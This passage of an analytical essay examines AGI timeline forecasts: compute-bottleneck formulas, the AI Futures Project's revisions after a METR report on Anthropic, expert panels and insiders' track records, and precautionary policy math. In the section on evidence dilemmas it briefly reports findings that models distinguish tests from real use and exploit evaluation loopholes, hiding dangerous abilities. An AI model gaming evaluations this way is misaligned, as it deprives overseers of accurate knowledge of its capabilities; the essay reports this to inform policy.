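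How serious this is depends on whether good thinking can replace computing power. One estimate, which Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that the overall pace of research is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the amount of work that researchers get done and C is their computing power. With C fixed, more work always helps, but by less and less. A harsher assumption is that each input is of little use without the other. If economists' elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.5 instead of Greenblatt's 1, the pace becomes

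1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C)

which can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times the original, while C stays the same. Applying both formulas to the estimates of how much AI helps researchers gives very different pictures. The row for early 2026 uses an estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic from *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos.

| Estimate of researchers' speedup | L | Overall pace, Greenblatt's formula | Overall pace, harsher formula |
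|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering work, early 2026 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's estimate, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff's self-reports, autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited AI researchers | No limit | No limit | 2.2 |

If Anthropic's staff really are 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that the company should be progressing almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Either the staff are exaggerating, or a shortage of computing power is already holding them back and the speedup is close to its limit. The trials with programmers make exaggeration more likely, and METR saw no sign that computing power was a serious bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted that analysis, so outsiders can't rule out that the speedup is near its limit.

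Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether computing power and researchers can replace each other. In one of their models they could, fairly easily, but in the other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments had become, they couldn't. The evidence is limited because the data cover only four companies over one decade and end before AI agents did much research.

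In practice, computing power is growing too. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually even if researchers get no faster. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wrote that such efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Pachocki says people in deep learning have often missed simple insights for years, and AI might find some insights like these without a huge experiment.

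These replies answer the claim that limited computing power will stop progress better than they answer the claim that it will prevent an explosion. Tripling the number of chips every year keeps research moving, but factories and power stations can't triple their output every few weeks. If the harsher formula is right, having AI do all of the thinking in AI research would only roughly double the pace, apart from any gains from new chips and more efficient experiments. That would make governments' work much harder, but it would fall far short of the singularity.

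### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues based their November forecast largely on METR's assessment. They combined the estimate of a doubled pace with the guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple way to get this figure is to assign AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

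2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Increasing the overall pace 1.7-fold takes more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers have to get about 2.6 times as much done. That is close to Kwa's figure of 2.5, which he derived from code output without using the index.

The 1.7 estimate depends heavily on METR's two judgements. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low figure METR said would not surprise it, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of only 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range Greenblatt had expected for this year. If the acceleration is 3, the speedup is 2.4. If progress has doubled but AI deserves only half the credit, the speedup is 1.4.

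METR's finding was very unlikely under the project's model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4%. So the group tried several other ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, some little more than simple extrapolations from recent data.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | What it assumes |
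|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | The pace stays at its current level |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reports are accurate and grow exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's record of which research tasks AI does | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones |
| Extend the extra uplift gained from each point on the index | July or December 2027 | Each further point keeps adding more than the last |
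| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | The loop exceeds the threshold without extra chips |
| Keep only the project's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The original model is sound apart from its settings |

Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, but they aren't independent evidence. Most use data from Anthropic, several use the same index, and all come from the same small group, who wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. More methods of this kind would do little to correct a mistake in METR's estimate.

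February 2027 is the least convincing date. To get it, the project ran its model with many different settings and kept only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. Because the model gives such a speedup a low probability, only runs with unusual settings remained, and if the model itself is wrong, those runs may be wrong in the same way. In the median remaining run, AI had already matched the median human researcher in September at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. That is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion, as reported by McCandlish, that AI still can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The date moves later when the project also requires a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

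Davidson's model assumes that software can improve explosively on existing chips, so it gives anyone who doubts the feedback loop no reason to believe in it. Extrapolating from the record of automated tasks will probably predict full automation too soon, because the record reflects the easier tasks and OpenAI has found that the hardest ones to automate become the bottleneck.

The method that extends research taste best shows what the forecast depends on, because it needs no further acceleration. It continues the current pace of progress in a straight line and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Even if sceptics are right about diminishing returns or chips, this date would not move very far. Their arguments matter more for what happens afterwards, including the project's estimate of a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

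The most important assumption behind the 2027 forecast is that research taste improves along with the index. A company would not replace its best human researchers with an AI that codes very well but chooses uninteresting experiments. Anthropic said in April that AI helped mainly with engineering work rather than research judgement, and METR was less sure that the acceleration extended to broader, less clearly specified tasks. Epoch AI similarly warned that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have shared in the faster progress that began in 2024. Naam objects that OpenAI's agents became reliable at longer real tasks much more slowly between June and October than forecasts like these had predicted.

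If AI's judgement is one to several years behind, as the tests of open-ended work suggest, a superhuman AI researcher is more likely to arrive after 2027 than in 2027. Until then, a company could keep a few dozen people to choose the experiments, leave most of the other work to AI, and improve its models at least twice as fast as before.

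## How far can forecasts and insiders' statements be trusted?

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, largely because of a METR report whose best evidence outsiders can't read. Six months earlier, an expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI itself, so readers have to judge forecasters by how they did on smaller questions and by what they were in a position to know.

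### Surveys and forecasting panels

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that the later date also allows for economic deployment. But the survey asked when all occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. More likely, many respondents had never thought hard about dates and were reacting to the wording. The AI Futures Project notes that answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

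The previous survey, in 2022, produced medians of 2060 and 2164. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains some of the change, but the later survey also drew on four more venues.

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 respondents about methods rather than dates. About three quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That view is compatible with AGI arriving soon if somebody quickly finds whatever current approaches lack.

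The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to ask more precise questions. It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and about 1,400 members of the public. One question, cited by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most panellists expect much less from AI than the leaders of AI companies do, though they disagree widely with one another.

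In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about AGI, defined as an AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast was a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

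The headline date of 2050 therefore leaves out a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Even people who ask precise questions can misread the answers. The institute reported in 2025 that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone who was sure progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to exaggerate, would have answered 25%. The institute corrected its report and the post that launched the panel, *Introducing LEAP*.

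Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasts combined to give a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The median had once been 50 years away. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which is assembling a model car, so poor robotics could push the forecast date back even if AI had automated all office work.

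| Who | When they answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | All occupations become automatable | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
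| Metaculus | February 2026 | An AI meets four conditions | 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Only Lifland and colleagues answered after METR's study and the autumn's results in mathematics, so some of the difference is probably due to when people answered.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would master benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk that included questions about three tests of language models. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave the results that actually occurred chances of 21%, 25% and 44%, while superforecasters gave them 9%, 7% and 20%. The superforecasters' three misses amount to one large mistake, because faster progress in language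 models would raise all the scores together. Multiplying their figures, which gives a chance of less than one in 700, would wrongly treat the three results as independent.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* similarly found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions of the same type. A forecaster who treated every outcome as equally likely would have scored zero.

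LEAP's forecasts about time horizons became outdated even faster. Its experts expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but three days before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take less than six months at the recent pace and about ten months at the slower pace METR found in 2025.

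Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude 28 years before that date. Todd, who had argued in a long article that AGI might well arrive by 2030, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

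Todd scored several groups' forecasts for the past 18 months and found that only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He chose what to score after the fact, and he relied heavily on benchmark scores and revenue, which have grown very quickly. He also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

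The panels have underestimated how well models would do on tests, but their forecasts about the economy have been about right. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this pattern. The underestimates are a good reason to think that AGI will come earlier than LEAP's date, but they don't show how much earlier, because most of them concerned work that a computer can mark.

One forecast bears directly on the November debate. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has since roughly doubled. That makes 8% look low, but the question required a tripling and remains unresolved.

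### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts, with reasons, for outsiders to see why they changed. It became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the scenario began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. The group kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year and "because it would be annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says several newspapers later exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

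The table gives median dates for AGI, by which the project means top-expert-dominating AI. The April 2026 row is approximate because the project reported only that its AGI dates had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
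| November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | About the end of 2027 |

The last row is also approximate, because the group gave only a range of 35 to 65% for the chance of AGI before 2028.

Timelines to AGI lengthened across the field in late 2025. Wiblin (2026) writes that they had shortened early that year, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but then became even longer than they were before those models appeared. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines partly because a critic who writes as titotal had found errors in its model. The group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but concedes a few mistakes. Lifland pushed his median back two years in July 2025 because of those corrections and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down.

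In December the group replaced the model. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder (a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat harder to reach) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five years:

- About two years came from expecting AI to help less with research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and had a bug.
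- About one year came from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new parameter estimates, of which 0.6 years was because AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

The group directly attributes only those 0.6 years to AI progressing more slowly than it had forecast. Most of the rest came from rethinking how research works. The largest change was accounting for diminishing returns, which the group had been wrong to ignore. But that correction now seems to have made this part of the forecast less accurate, because it led the group to expect a much smaller speedup than METR estimated eleven months later.

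In February 2026 the group graded its scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while AI's speedup of research, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of what the group had predicted. The project's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections.

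By August the group's estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70 and 90%. It admitted some clear misses, such as the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. In November it concluded from METR's report that the speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Models had improved since February, but a move from 17% of the forecast to ahead of schedule suggests that nobody was measuring the speedup well.

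The spring revision had come partly from data and partly from judgement. METR's time horizon kept growing quickly with new models, so both forecasters assumed faster doublings. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to the fact that some company researchers it respected were repeating their short forecasts in private.

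In August the group added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. If the uplift is U₀ now, an Automated Coder needs U₁, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated U₀ at 2, U₁ at 20 and d at five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Changing U₀ to 4, the uplift Anthropic's staff reported in April, gives September 2027. Changing it to 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030. The date therefore moves by more than two and a half years depending on the estimate of current uplift.

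Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that this method, the time horizon method and one based on revenue gave similar dates in the full model. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and had lengthened his doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been subconsciously confirming their existing views.

Three months later came the 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic, to which even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance. Suppose that he had given a 20% chance to a rival theory with much stronger feedback, and that the rival gave such a speedup a 30% chance. By Bayes' theorem, observing the speedup would raise the probability of the rival to

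(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 65%

But nobody observed the speedup directly. If METR had a one-in-five chance of reporting a large speedup when there wasn't one, the rival's probability would rise only to about 32%. So how far a reader should follow the group's revision depends mostly on how reliable METR's judgement is.

Changing a forecast in both directions is not a fault in itself. Good forecasts should move unpredictably, because a forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it immediately. Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that private information pointed towards shorter timelines and that he expected to shorten his own once he knew more. He also thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, but so far it has sped up.

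The size of the revisions is more worrying than their direction. Lifland's median date for AGI moved four years later over nine months, then about seven years earlier over the next ten months. An estimate that can move that far so quickly rests on weak evidence and will probably move again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, but that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

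### Company leaders as witnesses

Company leaders have a commercial motive to predict that AGI is close. Anthropic, for example, has been preparing to list its shares on the stock market. Wladawsky-Berger quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing".

Their calls for limits on how fast they may improve their own products don't fit this explanation very well. So far these calls have helped bring about a lawsuit and a public quarrel with the president, though rules might protect the largest companies from new rivals.

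Anthropic also has a reason to understate its progress. As Rodriguez explains, it has promised to take specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI lets it make two years' progress in one. In August it said that its models hadn't reached that point, and it invited METR to check. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's findings and thought Anthropic seemed to have reached that point already. A company that was only trying to impress investors would have had little reason to deny reaching it.

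Some former employees have been willing to lose money over their views. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. His median forecast for AGI was already 2029 when he joined, and it fell to 2027 by the end of his first year. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work at AI companies, where they then meet others who expect the same.

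Insiders judged the acceleration more accurately than outsiders did. About six weeks before METR published its report, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz asks why so many people needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months. One good reason is that the companies had been assessing themselves.

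The companies' dates have held up less well. In 2025 Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make this prediction precise enough to check and gave it a 6% chance. With a few months left, no released model comes close to what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But AI could write all the code without being able to do the rest of an engineer's job.

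One way to correct for this is Todd's rule of thumb that events take one to three times as long as the leaders say. Under that rule, Amodei's January forecast of one to two years becomes one to six years, or early 2027 to early 2032. This assumes that a correction based on short forecasts also works for longer ones, which nobody has tested.

Outside access should eventually make such corrections unnecessary, but METR isn't fully independent of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR's new rules would require recusal in such a case. No METR staff held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Unlike a bank examiner, METR also depends on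 the companies' goodwill for access.

Mother Jones adds evidence that the other forecasters didn't have in early November. On 18 November, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in OpenAI's own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. This doesn't contradict METR, which studied a different company, but a forecast for the whole industry that relies on Anthropic's figures should also give OpenAI's some weight.

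### Combining forecasts that share evidence

When several alarmed forecasts appear in the same month, they seem to confirm one another. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7. Asking an eleventh person from the same circle would add almost nothing, whereas one forecaster with separate evidence could add a lot.

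The forecasts of people who expect a superhuman AI researcher very soon are probably highly correlated. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as their biggest single influence, and it prompted many of the other revisions that month. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, and METR began as part of the research centre that Christiano founded. Greenblatt's estimates influenced Kokotajlo's model, and Greenblatt thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the post about Anthropic's prediction. None of this is improper, and the best-informed people in a small field will know each other, but they may also influence each other's forecasts. In 2024, Lifland shortened his timeline by a few years, which he attributed at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

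The panels' members are more varied, but many follow AI less closely. The panels have also made the same mistake about benchmarks several times in a row, and a large sample doesn't correct an error that most of its members share.

A reader can allow for all this by grouping forecasts according to the evidence behind them before averaging. If five people who have read METR's report each put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 60%, and a panel puts it at 10%, the average of the six forecasts is 52%. It falls to 35% if the five are counted as one source and the panel as another. Equal weights are only a starting point, and a reader concerned by the panels' poor record on benchmarks could reasonably give the first group more.

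It also helps to use different sources for different questions. Trends and insiders have better predicted how models will do on checkable tasks within a year or so, while the panels have done better on the economy. AGI depends on both checkable work and judgement, so the evidence favours a date well before LEAP's 2050 but doesn't justify confidence in 2027.

The most useful new evidence would come from people outside METR's social circle who don't rely on its data. For example, a government institute could repeat the study at OpenAI or Google and publish the evidence. Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, told critics of the redacted report that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

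## How a near date changes the case for precaution

Governments will have to decide what to do about AGI before anyone knows when it is coming. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes two mistakes ministers could make. They could pick whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they could wait for experts to agree, which probably won't happen until AGI is almost here and only the bluntest measures are left. The alternative is precaution, which means acting against a possible serious harm before there is strong evidence that it will occur.

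A near date for AGI strengthens the case for precautionary measures that take effect quickly, but it can weaken the case for slow ones.

### The precautionary principle

West Germany built its environmental policy on a duty of precaution, *Vorsorge*, in the 1970s. By the early 2000s, at least 14 international documents contained some version of the idea, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The versions differ a great deal. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. Under the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, whoever proposes a risky activity must bear the burden of proof.

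A government that followed the Rio version could not reject safety tests for AI just because nobody has proved that AGI is dangerous, though it could reject them for costing too much. Under the Wingspread version, a company might have to show that its next model would be safe before training it. Amodei's safety checkpoints also put the burden of proof on the developer, but only after a model has gained a dangerous ability.

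In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the weaker version of the precautionary principle, calling it quite sensible to regulate without decisive evidence of harm. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a company has to prove that training a model is safe, a government that stops the company should have to prove that stopping is safe too. It would need to show that no patient will die for lack of a drug the model would have found, and that no less careful country will build the model first. Nobody can prove that either training or stopping is safe, so the strong version forbids both.

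Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems useful only because people consider some of the risks and overlook the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, worry about whatever comes easily to mind, and often neglect how likely a disaster is. These habits could make people too cautious about AI after an event as memorable as the Hugging Face break-in, but they can also make people too relaxed, because a catastrophe that has never happened doesn't come easily to mind.

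Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for cases where the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can say how probable it is. He suggests that regulators may then do best to identify the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He also allows for extra caution about irreversible harms, and for margins of safety against harms that are less than catastrophic.

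This principle is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it against (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They then argued against acting on such estimates. But Sunstein treats the lack of a usable probability as one of the conditions for taking extra care. Narayanan and Kapoor would do better to argue that the precautions could cause catastrophes of their own, for instance by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

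That reply also exposes a weakness in Sunstein's principle. People who fear extinction and people who fear a permanent AI-backed dictatorship have different worst cases, and a measure that prevents one may make the other more likely. Because the principle also ignores probability, a regulator who followed it strictly would treat a possible catastrophe in 2027 the same as a possible one in 2060. To decide what to do this year, governments need at least a rough idea of the odds.

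### Evidence that comes too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose results they could monitor cheaply and which they could reverse if the choices proved wrong.

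The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio's team, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves rapidly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A government that waits to regulate AI may get more data, but of worse quality. Bengio's team found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Collingridge didn't face this difficulty and could assume that a technology's effects would become clearer with time.

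Companies have already had to act without proof. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They could respond quickly because they controlled the models and didn't have to wait for a law.

How early a government has to act depends on how much warning it will get. Suppose that clear evidence of a danger appears at time K, and that after time C it is too late to prevent the harm. A measure with lead time L, the time between deciding on it and its taking effect, has to begin by

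C − L

If a measure takes longer to introduce than the warning time the evidence provides, a government has to start work before the evidence arrives. With six months' warning, it could spend three months considering the evidence and still introduce a measure that takes three months. If a law takes two years to introduce, the government would have to start 18 months before the evidence appeared.

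This formula doesn't include the date of AGI. AGI could be 15 years away and still come with only six months' warning if AI suddenly became able to do all of its own research. It could also come next year and leave plenty of time to respond if its effects spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so they can oppose early rules without denying that very capable models may come soon. The AI Futures Project expects research to accelerate so quickly that there would be little time between the warning and the danger. That expectation supports its case for precaution as much as the 2027 date does.

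### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be better to delay an irreversible step even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. They were writing about the development of natural areas. A country that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

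Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is about as irreversible as flooding a valley, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a company thinks that publishing is worth 60 points if the model is harmless and costs 100 points if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 30%. Publishing now is worth

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12

points. That is more than zero, so it looks like a good idea. But suppose that a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model was dangerous, and that a harmless model would then be worth only 50 points because it came out late. Waiting is worth

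0.7 × 50 = 35

points. The delay costs 7 points in lost benefits and saves 30 points of expected harm.

The advantage of waiting depends on what the company learns from its tests. If the tests would catch fewer than about 23% of dangerous models, waiting is worse than publishing now. Models that recognise when they are being tested therefore weaken the case for both waiting and publishing, and make better testing more valuable than either.

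Opponents of regulation can use the same argument, since legislators who wait keep the chance to write a better law. Which argument is stronger depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. Legislators can write a law that expires after three years unless they renew it, but nobody can recall a published model. However, laws often stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, and a patient who dies during an unnecessary delay can't be brought back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way, so calling a harm irreversible doesn't settle much. He distinguishes option value from the idea that some losses are different in kind from others. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses, because it would leave nobody with any options and would be a loss unlike any other.

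### An example with three forecasts

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Let F(t) be the chance that AGI arrives within t years. Three people might see it like this:

| Forecast | 3 months | 15 months | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very near | 10% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Middle | 1% | 8% | 15% | 30% |
| Far | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The very near forecast is similar to the one the AI Futures Project made in November, and the far one would suit somebody who broadly agrees with LEAP's median expert. Assume for now that a measure helps only if it takes effect before AGI arrives. If a government starts today instead of d years later, the measure is in time in an extra

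F(L + d) − F(L)

of cases. Take a measure that needs three months, such as isolating AI agents better during tests, and a law that needs two years. Avoiding a one-year delay gains the following percentage points.

| | Very near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month measure | 40 | 7 | 1 |
| Two-year law | 10 | 15 | 2 |

Moving from the middle forecast to the very near one makes the case for starting the three-month measure today almost six times as strong, but the case for starting the law today a third weaker. On the very near forecast, even a law begun today has a 70% chance of coming too late, so delaying it by a year makes less difference.

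Anyone who believes the very near forecast should also put more effort into shortening lead times. If the government could achieve the law's purpose in three months, perhaps with powers it already has, it would gain F(2) − F(0.25), or 60 points, six times as much as it would gain by starting an ordinary law a year sooner. On the middle forecast, it would gain 14 points from the shortcut and 15 from the earlier start. *Pacing the Frontier* is consistent with this reasoning, because its signatories asked for tools that would let governments slow development quickly if they later decided to.

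Most people should be unsure which forecast is right. Someone who gives 20% weight to the very near forecast, 50% to the middle one and 30% to the far one gains about 12 points by starting the three-month measure now and 10 by starting the law now. Their uncertainty is a reason to do both.

Points alone don't show whether a measure is worth its cost. Let h be the chance that AGI causes a disaster if nobody takes the measure, a the share of that risk the measure averts, and D the damage. Having the measure a year sooner costs c. There is also a chance q that a year of study would show the measure to be a mistake, and undoing the mistake would cost M. Starting now is then worthwhile if

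[F(L + d) − F(L)] × h × a × D > c + qM

The term qM on the right is the value of learning by waiting, which is larger when mistakes are harder to undo.

Suppose that h is 10%, a is 20% and D is $1 trillion. The left side comes to this:

| | Very near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month measure | $8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Two-year law | $2 billion | $3 billion | $0.4 billion |

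Suppose also that c is $0.5 billion, q is 20% and M is $5 billion, which makes the right side $1.5 billion. The law is then worth starting now on the very near and middle forecasts. The three-month measure is clearly worth starting on the very near forecast but falls just short on the middle one. If undoing the measure would cost only $1 billion, the right side drops to $0.7 billion, and the measure is clearly worth starting on the middle forecast too. On the far forecast, the government should wait in every case.

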